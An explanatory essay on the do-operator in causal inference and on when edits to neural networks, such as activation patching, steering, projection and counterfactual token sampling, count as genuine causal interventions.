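# The do-operator and edits to neural networks: when an edit supports a causal claim

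## What does the do-operator do to a causal model?

The do-operator is a notation from causal inference, the study of how to identify causes and their effects. The expression do(X = x) represents an action that sets a variable X to the value x from outside the system, regardless of the value X would otherwise have had. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the operator in the 1990s, along with rules for calculating the effects of such an action. It is now the standard way to write an intervention in a causal model.

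Researchers who study neural networks borrow this idea. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Researchers can change what happens in between by overwriting a number the network has computed, cutting a connection, changing a weight, or swapping a layer. If the output then changes, they usually report that the edited part causes the behaviour. Causal theory supports that claim when the edit does to the network what the do-operator does to a causal model, but many edits do something else. Telling these edits apart requires an exact account of what the do-operator does, which is easiest to give for a system with three variables and no neural network.

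### Variables, mechanisms and arrows

A structural causal model has two kinds of variables. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Each endogenous variable has a mechanism, which is a function that computes its value from other variables. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the model as the exogenous variables, the endogenous variables, the functions, and a probability distribution over the exogenous values. That distribution is the model's only source of randomness, so the functions determine every endogenous value once the exogenous values are set.

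A causal graph has an arrow from W to V whenever the mechanism of V uses W, and W is then called a parent of V. In the models that matter here, no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself, so one can compute the variables in order, parents first, and get exactly one answer. The graph contains less information than the functions because it doesn't show how a mechanism combines its inputs. In the gas grill example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the height of the flame equals the gas level multiplied by 1 if someone has pressed the igniter and by 0 if not. The graph has arrows into the flame from both the gas level and the igniter, but it doesn't show that the two are multiplied.

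This section uses the standard example of a barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes from a 1969 work by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Air pressure is low with probability 0.3. Low pressure always lowers the barometer's needle, and high pressure always leaves it high. A storm follows low pressure with probability 0.8 and high pressure with probability 0.1. The model has three endogenous variables (pressure, needle, storm) and two arrows, from pressure to needle and from pressure to storm, with no arrow between needle and storm. The exogenous variables stand for whatever sets the pressure and for everything besides pressure that determines whether a storm occurs.

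### Seeing a low needle and forcing one

Pressure and storm can combine in four ways. The needle's position depends on whether anyone interferes with it.

| Pressure | Storm | Probability | Needle, left alone | Needle, held low by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | yes | 0.24 | low | low |
| low | no | 0.06 | low | low |
| high | yes | 0.07 | high | low |
| high | no | 0.63 | high | low |

Somebody who walks past the barometer and sees a low needle can rule out the two high-pressure rows. What remains has a total probability of 0.30, of which 0.24 comes with a storm, so the chance of a storm is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. Somebody who opens the case and pushes the needle down can rule out nothing, because the needle would now be low in every row. The chance of a storm is 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31, exactly what it was before anyone touched the instrument. In symbols:

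P(storm | needle = low) = 0.8

P(storm | do(needle = low)) = 0.31

The first expression is an ordinary conditional probability. *Actions and their Effects* (Gutmann, 2025), a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, describes conditioning as a filter that keeps the outcomes matching the observation and rescales their probabilities. An intervention changes the process that generates the outcomes.

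Observing a variable and setting it sometimes give the same probability for an outcome. In this model, a storm has probability 0.8 when low pressure is observed, and it would have the same probability if an intervention lowered the pressure, because nothing influences both the pressure and the storm. The pressure does influence both the needle and the storm, so a low needle is evidence about the weather only while the pressure moves the needle.

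### One mechanism replaced by a constant

The calculation behind 0.31 starts by replacing the needle's mechanism, "copy the pressure", with "low". The mechanisms of pressure and storm stay the same, as does the distribution over the exogenous values. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, presents the do-operator as this kind of substitution, in which one replaces the assignment X := f(P, U) with X := x and computes probabilities in the resulting model. Economists had the idea well before Pearl. Bareinboim and colleagues trace it to work by Haavelmo in 1943, and Strotz and Wold wrote of "wiping out" an equation in 1960.

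A constant depends on no other variable, so every arrow into X disappears. Arrows out of X remain because they belong to the mechanisms of other variables, which the intervention doesn't change. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (Makhija, 2026) proves this familiar observation as a theorem and checks the proof with a proof assistant. The theorem says that replacing the chosen mechanisms with constants and then drawing the dependency graph gives the same result as drawing the graph first and then erasing the arrows into the chosen variables. The proof has two cases. A variable that the intervention sets has a constant mechanism, so it has no incoming arrows under either procedure. Any other variable keeps its original mechanism, so it keeps all its incoming arrows.

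Makhija's example is a chain A → B → C, in which A equals an exogenous value u, B equals A plus another exogenous value, and C equals twice B. Under do(B = 7), A = u, B = 7, and C = 14. A keeps its value because it is upstream of B. C changes, but it still equals twice B.

Makhija points out that erasing arrows and replacing mechanisms are separate operations. The graph that remains after erasing arrows is the same for do(B = 7) and do(B = 8). The value the experimenter imposed appears only in the mechanisms, so describing an intervention only by the arrows it cuts leaves out that value.

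Interventions on different variables give the same model in either order, and when two interventions set the same variable, the later one replaces the earlier. Setting a variable can change an outcome only if a chain of arrows leads from the variable to the outcome, which is why holding the needle down left the probability of a storm at 0.31. But such a chain does not guarantee an effect. Let A be 0 or 1, let B copy A, and let Y be 1 exactly when A and B differ. Y depends on A both directly and through B, yet Y is 0 whether the experimenter sets A to 0 or to 1, because the two effects cancel. An intervention that has no effect is therefore only weak evidence that the variable does not help produce the outcome.

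### The truncated factorisation

The same operation has a form in probabilities. Suppose the exogenous influences on the different variables are independent, as they are for the barometer. The probability of any complete outcome is then a product with one factor per variable, each factor giving the probability of that variable's value given its parents:

P(pressure, needle, storm) = P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

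Under do(needle = low) the middle factor drops out. An outcome with a low needle has probability P(pressure) × P(storm | pressure), and an outcome with a high needle has probability zero. Adding up over the two pressures gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. For variables X₁ to Xₙ in general, with paᵢ for the values of the parents of Xᵢ, the rule reads:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xₖ = a)) = the product of P(xᵢ | paᵢ) over every i except k, if xₖ = a; otherwise 0

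This is the truncated factorisation, the old product with one term removed. It is useful in practice because every remaining term can be estimated from data collected before anyone intervened. Gutmann applies it to hospital data from 1986 on two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But surgeons tended to send large stones, which are harder to treat, to open surgery, so stone size influenced both the choice of treatment and the result. Cutting the arrow from size to treatment means averaging each treatment's success rates for small and large stones, weighted by how common each size was among all the patients. This gives 83.3% for open surgery and 77.9% for the other procedure, which reverses the ranking. The calculation assumes that the graph is correct. If surgeons had also been choosing by some other feature of the patient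 that affects recovery, the corrected figures would be wrong too.

### The one change to the graph that the theory permits

The do-operator changes a causal graph by cutting all the arrows into the variable that is set. It fixes that variable's value and leaves every other mechanism alone. Since the do-operator itself alters the graph, altering the graph is not enough to make an edit untrustworthy. The useful distinction is between this one permitted change and all other changes.

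One could also edit the barometer model by adding an arrow from the needle to the storm, or by raising the probability of a storm on high-pressure days from 0.1 to 0.5 while holding the needle low. With the second edit, the probability of a storm would be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59. The arithmetic is correct, but 0.59 is no longer the effect of the needle, because the edit also changed how storms depend on pressure. Soft interventions lie between such edits and the strict do-operation. They give a variable a new function that may still depend on other variables.

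### Modularity

Strictly, do(needle = low) produces a different model, in which the experimenter has set the needle's value and left the other mechanisms unchanged. The new model's behaviour can still answer a question about the original because both models produce the answer in the same way. The storm is still the same function of pressure, and the pressure still comes from the same source.

That reasoning assumes modularity, which means that each mechanism can change while the rest stay fixed. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of a garden hose: turning it on wets the ground but does not change how rain wets the ground. The truncated factorisation reflects this assumption by leaving all the other factors unchanged. According to the paper, do-calculus, Pearl's set of rules for deriving the effects of interventions from other information, also requires modularity.

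Modularity is easy to satisfy on paper, since anyone can strike out one equation in a list. Whether a physical act corresponds to striking out that equation and no other is an empirical question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes two cases in which the act fails to correspond, although the experimenter intends to set only one variable. In the first, an experimenter looks up the air pressure and sets the barometer to match. The pressure still determines the reading, so with the numbers above, storms would follow 80% of the low settings, just as they would without an intervention. In the second, patients recover because receiving a pill reassures them, while the drug inside it does nothing. Giving the drug therefore affects recovery by a route that bypasses the drug itself.

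The same entry shows how much of a model's causal content depends on what happens when mechanisms change one at a time. Suppose

Y = aX + U

Z = bX + cY + V

where U and V are exogenous. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V. The pair that keeps the equation for Y and uses this new one for Z has exactly the same solutions as the original pair, so no quantity of recorded data on X, Y and Z could favour either. Now push Y up by one unit, by intervention. On the original equations Z rises by c. On the rewritten ones it stays where it was, because Y no longer occurs in the equation for Z. At most one of the two can be a correct causal model, and finding out which takes an intervention or some prior knowledge of how the system works. Philosophers have also tried to derive modularity instead of assuming it: *A Theory of Structural Determination*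 offers an account of correct structural equations that is meant to guarantee it.

### Pearl's ladder

Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The first, association, covers what an observation indicates about other variables, such as how likely a storm is when a barometer's needle is low. The second, intervention, covers what would follow from an action, such as how likely a storm is if someone forces the needle low. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened otherwise, given what did happen, such as whether a storm that broke under low pressure would have broken under high pressure.

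Answers on a lower rung almost never settle questions on a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that they do is zero. The barometer's 0.8 and 0.31 illustrate the difference between the first rung and the second. The difference between the second and third is easier to overlook, but the same example can show it with two ways of specifying the storm's mechanism.

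In the first version, the model draws one random number between 0 and 1 each day. A storm breaks if the number is below 0.8 on a low-pressure day, or below 0.1 on a high-pressure day. If the pressure was low and a storm broke, the number was below 0.8. The chance that it was also below 0.1, so that a storm would have broken under high pressure too, is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. In the second version, the model draws two independent numbers, one for low pressure and one for high. A storm on a low-pressure day then gives no information about the high-pressure number, so the chance that a storm would have broken under high pressure is 0.1.

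Both versions produce the table given earlier and give the same result for every intervention, so no experiment on the weather could tell them apart. According to the short note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, randomised trials can answer questions on the second rung, while questions on the third require the functions themselves, or at least some of their properties. Nobody has those functions in full for the weather. A neural network may be a more favourable case, because every operation in it can be inspected.

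## In what sense is a trained network a causal model?

A trained neural network is a collection of functions that compute numbers from other numbers, and a structural causal model requires little more than that. The functions are fixed once training ends, and anyone with a copy of the network can read them. Describing the network as a causal model therefore mostly means choosing what to treat as a variable.

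### The parts of a transformer

Researchers most often edit transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the sequence, the network keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that starts out as an encoding of the token there. The network then applies its layers in order, and each layer computes an update for every position and adds it to the vector there. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

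Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, forms a weighted average of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and applies a simple non-linear function to it. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

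Training sets a network's weights, which are the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes on a particular input, such as the output of one head at one position, or the residual stream after the fifth layer. Each component adds to the residual stream without replacing what is already there, so almost every component has a bypass, meaning routes from input to output that go around it.

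### A forward pass as a list of mechanisms

One computation from input to output is a forward pass. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the forward pass of a small network as three equations:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

The input X is the exogenous variable. The two sets of hidden activations and the output are endogenous, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are their mechanisms. Only the choice of input is random. As Asiaee points out, once the input and the edit are fixed, the network has one definite state rather than a distribution over states.

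The functions determine the arrows, as in any causal model. In a transformer, an attention head's output can have arrows into every later component at the same position and, through attention, into components at later positions. Layers run in order, so no chain of arrows returns to its start.

The weights have no arrows into them and can be treated as constants in the functions. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) instead treat them as variables in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, so changing a weight also counts as setting a variable. Both are legitimate ways to write the same network.

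### A toy network with two routes

A much smaller network is enough to show most of what can go wrong with an edit. Its input x is 0 or 1. A component M copies x, and so does a second component B, which is the bypass around M. The output Y combines the two in one of two ways:

Y = M × B, or Y = the larger of M and B

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) describes the general class of such models, in which every endogenous variable is 0 or 1 and every mechanism is a logical function. Multiplying values then computes "and", and taking the larger value computes "or".

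| Input x | Edit | Output if Y = M × B | Output if Y = the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | set M to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | set M to 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without edits, both versions return x, so ordinary runs can't distinguish them. Their outputs differ only when M and B have different values, which no input produces. Editing M makes the values differ and shows how the output function handles that case.

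### What is known and what remains a choice

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) write in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and set a neural network's smallest variables with perfect precision, unlike those of weather, brains or economies. They add that, in an obvious sense, people already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since its weights and functions account for everything it does.

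Because a trained network's functions are already known, experiments on it serve a different purpose. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes an intervention as a way to test an unknown causal model, and observes that intervening on a network's neurons reveals causal links to the neurons downstream, which the architecture already shows. Researchers edit a network to compute one of the many consequences of its functions that no one can work out by reading billions of weights.

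The other unusual advantage is that a researcher can run a network on an input, run it again on the same input with one activation changed, and compare the two outputs. A doctor who gives a patient a drug cannot observe what would have happened to that patient, on that day, without it. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) aims to bound the answers to such questions about individual cases when the causal model is not fully specified, whereas a network's file provides the specification.

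The file doesn't specify which of its quantities to treat as variables, though. In the toy network, one could treat M and B as two variables, or treat the pair (M, B) as a single variable L. With L, the graph is a plain chain, x → L → Y, with no bypass. Running the network on x = 1 with L set to its value from x = 0 gives an output of 0 in both versions, as if the input had been 0. Setting only M to its value from x = 0 gives 0 in one version and 1 in the other. Both graphs describe the network correctly, but they define different interventions on it.

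The residual stream allows the same choice on a larger scale. After any given layer, the stream across all positions is a variable like L, because everything the later layers use passes through it. Overwriting all of it makes the network produce the other input's output, which reveals very little about how the network computes that output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes a trade-off. A whole residual vector may act as a bottleneck, which makes chains of cause and effect easy to follow, but such a large unit is hard to interpret. Single neurons and attention heads are more likely to have a recognisable meaning, but there is no reason to expect any one of them to be a bottleneck, and an effect on one of them may never reach the output.

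Activation patching usually works at a grain between these extremes. It overwrites an activation in one run with the value it took in a run on another input. In the example from *PatchLens* (2026), a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt, replaces the activation at one layer and one token position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run, and checks whether the answer moves towards "Paris". The other positions can still carry information from the Colosseum prompt to the output, bypassing the patch. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) lists the grain of the patch, the choice of prompts and the choice of score among the things that affect a patching result.

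A more ambitious choice is to use variables that stand for concepts, such as "the subject of the sentence is plural", rather than single activations. Geiger and colleagues expect each such concept to be spread over many neurons, some of them shared with other concepts. Causal abstraction relates these high-level variables to activations, and how they are related greatly affects whether an edit supports a claim about what would have happened.

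### Does patching yield counterfactuals?

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) treats activation patching as a do-operation on the network's computational graph, which would put it on at least the second rung of Pearl's ladder. Whether it also reaches the third is disputed. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it generally does not. They hold that patching and similar edits support claims about how an edit changes some measure of behaviour over a set of prompts, but that claims about what the output would have been for the same prompt under an unobserved intervention "remain largely unverifiable without ...".

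Joshi and colleagues base their argument on the three steps by which Pearl computes a counterfactual. Abduction infers the values of the exogenous variables from what happened, action applies the do-operator, and prediction computes the outcome with the inferred values held fixed. They apply these steps to the Eiffel Tower prompt and ask what the model would have output if layer 5 had taken the value it takes on the Colosseum prompt. They say that standard patching carries out the action but lacks the structural model that abduction and prediction need. For abduction, they ask what in the model's internal state, beyond the recorded activations, led it from the prompt to "Paris".

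In a single forward pass, the prompt and the weights determine every activation, and the researcher has both. (Rounding can differ slightly between runs on some hardware, but deterministic settings prevent this.) The researcher therefore performs abduction by keeping the prompt and prediction by running the remaining layers. In this example, the researcher can even know the result in advance, because Joshi and colleagues define each layer's activations as a function of the previous layer's alone. Overwriting all of layer 5 must therefore yield whatever the model outputs on the Colosseum prompt.

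The second and third rungs usually differ because some exogenous variables are unknown, such as the day's random numbers in the barometer model. In a deterministic network, no exogenous variable is unknown once the input is fixed. The edited network therefore has only one possible output for that input, and that output is the counterfactual.

Joshi and colleagues come close to granting this. In an example about a model that refuses harmful requests, they accept that third-rung evidence supports the claim that the intervention would have caused refusal on this forward pass. They leave open when patching coincides with a counterfactual in transformers. The two always coincide if the variable is an activation, the input is fixed and the output is the list of next-token probabilities.

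Their warning applies more strongly when researchers report only an average. Suppose an edit turns refusal into compliance on half of the prompts and compliance into refusal on the other half. The refusal rate stays the same although every answer has changed. Comparing the runs with and without the edit shows the counterfactual for each prompt, but a reader who sees only the average has only interventional (second-rung) evidence. Even an exact result for one prompt doesn't establish what the edit does on another.

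Counterfactuals about high-level variables are harder to evaluate. Suppose that x = 1 in the toy network stands for a plural subject, and that Y is the larger of M and B. Would the output still have been 1 if the network had represented the subject as singular? Setting M or B alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, while setting both to 0 changes it to 0. These results are exact counterfactuals about activations, but they can't answer the question about the subject until someone establishes which activations represent its grammatical number, and rerunning the network more precisely can't establish that.

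Joshi and colleagues have a strong case here. They point out that nobody can test whether a network handles sentiment separately from topic without examples in which one changes while the other stays the same. If the two always vary together in the data, a method may recover a direction that mixes them. An edit along that direction will have a definite effect, but not one that can be attributed to either concept alone. Most of the disagreement disappears once a claim specifies whether its variable is an activation or a concept. Patching computes counterfactuals about activations, and treating one as a counterfactual about sentiment requires further evidence that the activation corresponds to the concept.

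Some of the remaining confusion comes from the word "counterfactual". Mueller uses it to describe any activation a component would not naturally take on the given input, without making a claim about rungs. *The Tangled Web They Weave* builds what it calls coherent counterfactual ablations by changing the input and running the unchanged network on it. Suppose x = 1 in the toy network where Y is the larger of M and B, and we ask what Y would be if M were 0. Overwriting M gives Y = 1. Changing the input so that the network computes M = 0 gives Y = 0, because B changes too. Pearl's procedure is to overwrite M, since this keeps the exogenous value and replaces one mechanism.

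### Sampled text and the sampler's noise

To generate text, a sampler picks one token using the network's output probabilities and appends it, and the network then runs again on the longer text. If the sampler always picked the most probable token, the text would be as deterministic as a single forward pass, but it usually draws at random. Two runs of the unedited network can therefore produce different texts, so a difference between one edited and one unedited text may be partly or entirely due to chance.

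Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, bring the sampler into the causal model. At step i the network computes a distribution Dᵢ from the text so far, and the sampler picks the token

Tᵢ = f(Dᵢ, Uᵢ)

where Uᵢ is random noise. The noise is exogenous, like the prompt. To find out how a text would have continued had one token been different, one keeps all the tokens before it, makes the change, and recomputes each later token from the altered text, using the noise that was originally drawn at that step.

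In an illustration by Chatzi and colleagues, a model says its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and samples with new noise, the model might continue with "Thanks for asking." With the original noise, it continues by calling purple the colour of lavender, which preserves the structure of the first answer. To reuse the original noise, Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every step. Restarting from the same random seed isn't enough, because the edited text already includes part of the answer, so the first random draw would go to a later token than before.

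Holding the noise fixed has a definite meaning only if we know how the sampler turns noise into tokens, because different samplers can produce the same probabilities. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and an edit changes them to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. One ordinary sampler lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and picks the token where a random point lands. A draw of 0.65 picks B before the edit, when B covers 0.4 to 0.7, but C after it, when C covers 0.6 to 1. The token changes from B to C even though the edit raised both probabilities equally.

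Another sampler uses the Gumbel-max trick, which adds independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If it picked B before the edit, it cannot switch to C, because the probabilities of B and C have risen by the same factor and B's total is still higher than C's. Chatzi and colleagues chose this sampler because it has counterfactual stability, meaning that the choice changes to another token only if the original token's probability has fallen relative to that token's. For example, if the sampler picks A when A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4, it still picks A after an edit that raises A's probability to 0.7.

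Both samplers match the network's probabilities before and after the edit, so token frequencies can't show which one was used. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) makes the general point that even a perfectly accurate model of outcomes doesn't determine how a particular piece of noise under one action corresponds to noise under another. A researcher who runs the sampler can establish this correspondence for that system by reading the sampler's code and recording its noise. But the counterfactual text then depends on the sampler as well as the network's weights.

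When only the text survives, Ravfogel and colleagues assume a Gumbel sampler and infer noise that could have produced it. At each position, their algorithm draws the highest total (score plus noise) for the token that appeared, draws lower totals for all the others, and subtracts the network's scores to get the noise. This is abduction, and it yields one plausible set of noise values out of many. They justify the choice of sampler by its simplicity and by precedent in the study of human choice, and they acknowledge that other choices are possible. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) changes a target score in the prompt and replays the inferred noise to produce a similar piece of student writing at a different level.

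Ravfogel and colleagues then used their method to look for side effects. One edit they tested changes some of the weights of GPT2-XL, an older language model, so that it places the Louvre in Rome. They generated 500 continuations of the opening words of Wikipedia sentences, which had no particular connection to the Louvre, and regenerated each one with the edited model and the inferred noise. An edit that affected only its target would have left nearly all of them unchanged. The normalised edit distance between the originals and the new versions, which measures how much of the text changed, was 10–15%, and this kind of edit was the most precise of those tested. On 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the new versions moved it to Rome and the rest kept it in Paris. Other details also changed. For example, a founding in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre became a founding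 in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian.

Those figures don't isolate the edit's effect on any single prediction, because generated text feeds back into the network. Once "Rome" has replaced "Paris", the network computes every later token from a text about Rome, so it is more likely to name a pope as the founder even if the edit has no further influence. Ravfogel and colleagues note that small differences build up quickly this way. An activation edit at a single token can also affect later predictions without changing that token, since attention heads at later positions may use the altered activation. One can separate the edit's own effect from the effect of the changed words by giving the edited and unedited networks the same finished text and comparing their next-token probabilities at each position.

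## How can one tell whether an edit is a do-operation?

Whether an edit to a network is a do-operation depends on what replaces the old mechanism and which quantities count as variables. The same edit sometimes qualifies under one choice of variables but not under another.

### Hard, soft and interventional edits

Geiger and colleagues define three classes of edit. A hard intervention, or do-operation, replaces a mechanism with a constant. A soft intervention replaces it with another function. An interventional is a rule that takes the old mechanism and returns a new one. Each class contains the one before it, since a constant is a function, and a rule can ignore the old mechanism and always return the same function. Some authors call hard interventions "structural", and Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, call interventionals "parametric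 interventions".

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the classes with two variables. X is a whole number from 0 to 9, and Y is true when X is greater than 5. Setting Y to "true" is a hard intervention, after which Y no longer depends on X. Replacing Y's mechanism with "true when X is at most 5" is a soft intervention. The rule "negate whatever mechanism Y has" is an interventional. The soft intervention and the interventional produce the same edited model, in which Y still depends on X. They differ only when applied again, because repeating the soft intervention changes nothing, while repeating the interventional restores the original mechanism.

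An interventional can also make changes that no do-operation could. Suppose a rule negates Y's mechanism and sets X to 6 when Y is true and to 0 when Y is false. If Y is true, X is 6, which makes Y false. If Y is false, X is 0, which makes Y true, so the edited model has no consistent state. This is also a graph-modifying edit, because X now depends on Y.

Researchers usually make much less drastic interventions on networks, and many of these just add something to a variable's old value. Such a shift leaves the arrows into the variable in place. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) warns that shifts and hard interventions therefore spread through a linear model differently. In Makhija's chain, where B is A plus an exogenous value and C is twice B, adding 1 to both A and B raises C by 4, because B rises by 2, once from its own shift and once from A's. If an experimenter instead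 sets both A and B, C is twice the value chosen for B, regardless of the value chosen for A.

### Repeating edits and changing their order

Hard interventions obey two laws. Edits to different variables give the same result in any order, and a later edit to the same variable overwrites an earlier one. Geiger and colleagues test other kinds of edit against these laws, and call a collection of edits that obeys them an intervention algebra.

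Suppose a component's activation is the vector h = (3, 1). Adding the steering vector (2, 0) gives (5, 1), and adding it again gives (7, 1), because the second addition builds on the first instead of overwriting it. Setting the first coordinate of h to 2 gives (2, 1), and setting it to 2 again changes nothing.

Changing the coordinates can't turn the addition into a do-operation on h. In any coordinates, a do-operation on part of h means converting h to those coordinates, setting some of them to fixed values, and converting back. Doing this twice has the same effect as doing it once, because the values are already in place the second time. Adding (2, 0) twice shifts h by (4, 0) instead of (2, 0).

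*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) gives the update rules of three steering methods, and in general none of them overwrites. Contrastive activation addition adds a fixed multiple of the difference between a layer's average activations on positive and negative examples. K-Steer trains a classifier to recognise kinds of behaviour from the activations, then moves the activation a step in the direction that improves the classifier's score. The step depends on the current activation, so a second step may point in a different direction. COAST, a method for models that control robots, multiplies the activation by a matrix. Multiplication overwrites only if multiplying twice gives the same result as multiplying once. A matrix that sets the first coordinate to zero has this property, but one that halves the coordinate turns (3, 1) into (1.5, 1) and then (0.75, 1).

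Geiger and colleagues prove that the two laws capture the whole algebra of hard interventions. If a sequence of edits obeys the laws, one can delete each edit that a later one overwrites and sort the rest into a standard order, which leaves a list of variables with one value for each. One can identify the variables from the edits alone, because edits that overwrite each other belong to the same variable.

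An edit that fails the test is not a do-operation, but one that passes may still be a soft intervention. Geiger and colleagues also prove that soft interventions on single variables obey both laws. Replacing Y's mechanism with one function and then with another leaves only the second function, just as setting Y twice leaves only the second value. An edit that passes is a do-operation only if the new mechanism is a constant, so that the edited variable has the value the experimenter chose whatever the network's input.

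### Directions that overlap

Researchers often edit a direction in an activation vector rather than one of its coordinates. To remove a direction, they usually subtract the activation's component along it, an operation called orthogonal projection. For an activation h and a direction u of length 1, the edited activation is h − (h · u)u, where h · u is the dot product.

Suppose someone wants to remove two directions, u = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), from h = (3, 1). The result depends on which comes first:

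u, then w: (3, 1) → (0, 1) → (−0.48, 0.36)

w, then u: (3, 1) → (1.44, −1.08) → (0, −1.08)

In the first line, removing u leaves (0, 1), whose component along w is 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (−0.48, 0.36). The first edit had set the component along u to zero, but the second changed it to −0.48 because w points partly along u.

Each removal is a legitimate do-operation on its own. Repeating it changes nothing, and it sets the coordinate along its direction to zero while leaving the perpendicular coordinate unchanged. The two removals together are not a legitimate do-operation because they don't act on separate variables. They would if the directions were perpendicular, since subtracting one component would then leave the other unchanged.

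A change of basis repairs the problem. Any vector in the plane is a sum of some amount of u and some amount of w, and for this activation

h = 2.25u + 1.25w

These two amounts can serve as the variables. Setting the amount of u to zero leaves 1.25w, which is (0.75, 1). Setting the amount of w to zero leaves 2.25u, which is (2.25, 0). Setting both to zero, in either order, gives (0, 0). The same fix works for any number of directions as long as they are linearly independent, meaning none is a linear combination of the others.

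The repair also changes what removing u does. Orthogonal projection turned (3, 1) into (0, 1), whereas setting the amount of u to zero turns it into (0.75, 1). Both edits set to zero something one could reasonably call "how much u there is", but projection keeps the perpendicular coordinate fixed, while the new edit keeps the amount of w fixed. A report of removing u is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the edit kept fixed.

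### Redescribing the variables

Changing the basis is one way to give the same system new variables. Geiger and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the original variable is a whole number and the edit fixes one of its digits. Fixing the tens digit of 4,271 at 5 gives 4,251. This edit is an interventional on the whole number, because the result depends on the number that was there. But fixing the tens digit again overwrites the earlier value, and fixing the tens and units digits gives the same result in either order. If each digit is a variable, the edit is a hard intervention.

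The general version uses a bijection, a translation τ that matches every state of the old variables with exactly one state of the new ones, so that nothing is lost in either direction. Let F stand for all the mechanisms of the original model together, so that F takes a complete state v and returns the value each mechanism assigns. The redescribed model has the mechanisms

F*(v*) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v*)))

It translates a state back into the old variables, applies the old mechanisms, and translates the result forward again. Let S be the operation that sets some of the new variables to constants. The matching edit to the original model is

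new F(v) = τ⁻¹(S(τ(F(v))))

This edit computes the values the old mechanisms would give, translates them into the new variables, overwrites the chosen variables, and translates back. Because it uses the old mechanisms, the edit is an interventional on the original variables. Geiger and colleagues prove that it corresponds exactly to the hard intervention S on the redescribed model. Running the edited original model and translating the result gives the same state as redescribing the model first and then applying S.

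The proof starts from a state v of the edited original, which satisfies v = τ⁻¹(S(τ(F(v)))). Applying τ to both sides gives τ(v) = S(τ(F(v))). Since τ(F(v)) = F*(τ(v)), this becomes τ(v) = S(F*(τ(v))), which is the condition for τ(v) to be a state of the redescribed model under the hard intervention. The same steps work in reverse. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) similarly defines a "distributed" do-intervention by translating a model, intervening and translating back.

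Geiger and colleagues apply the theorem to a small network whose two inputs, X₁ and X₂, are 0 or 1. Two hidden neurons, Y₁ and Y₂, store the inputs in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes the two. The output Z undoes the tilt and is 1 exactly when the recovered inputs add up to 2, so the network computes "X₁ and X₂". The neurons take these values:

| X₁, X₂ | Y₁, Y₂ | Z |
|---|---|---|
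| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94, −0.34 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.34, 0.94 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.28, 0.60 | 1 |

The redescription rotates the two neurons by 20 degrees in the opposite direction. The first new variable then copies X₁, the second copies X₂, and Z indicates whether they add up to 2.

Suppose the input is (0, 1), and an experimenter wants to know what the network would do if its hidden layer represented X₁ as 1. In the new coordinates, this means setting the first variable, Z, to 1 instead of 0. The edit changes neuron Y₁ from 0.34 to 1.28 and neuron Y₂ from 0.94 to 0.60. On the input (0, 0), the same edit would change the neurons to 0.94 and −0.34, so it doesn't set either neuron to a constant.

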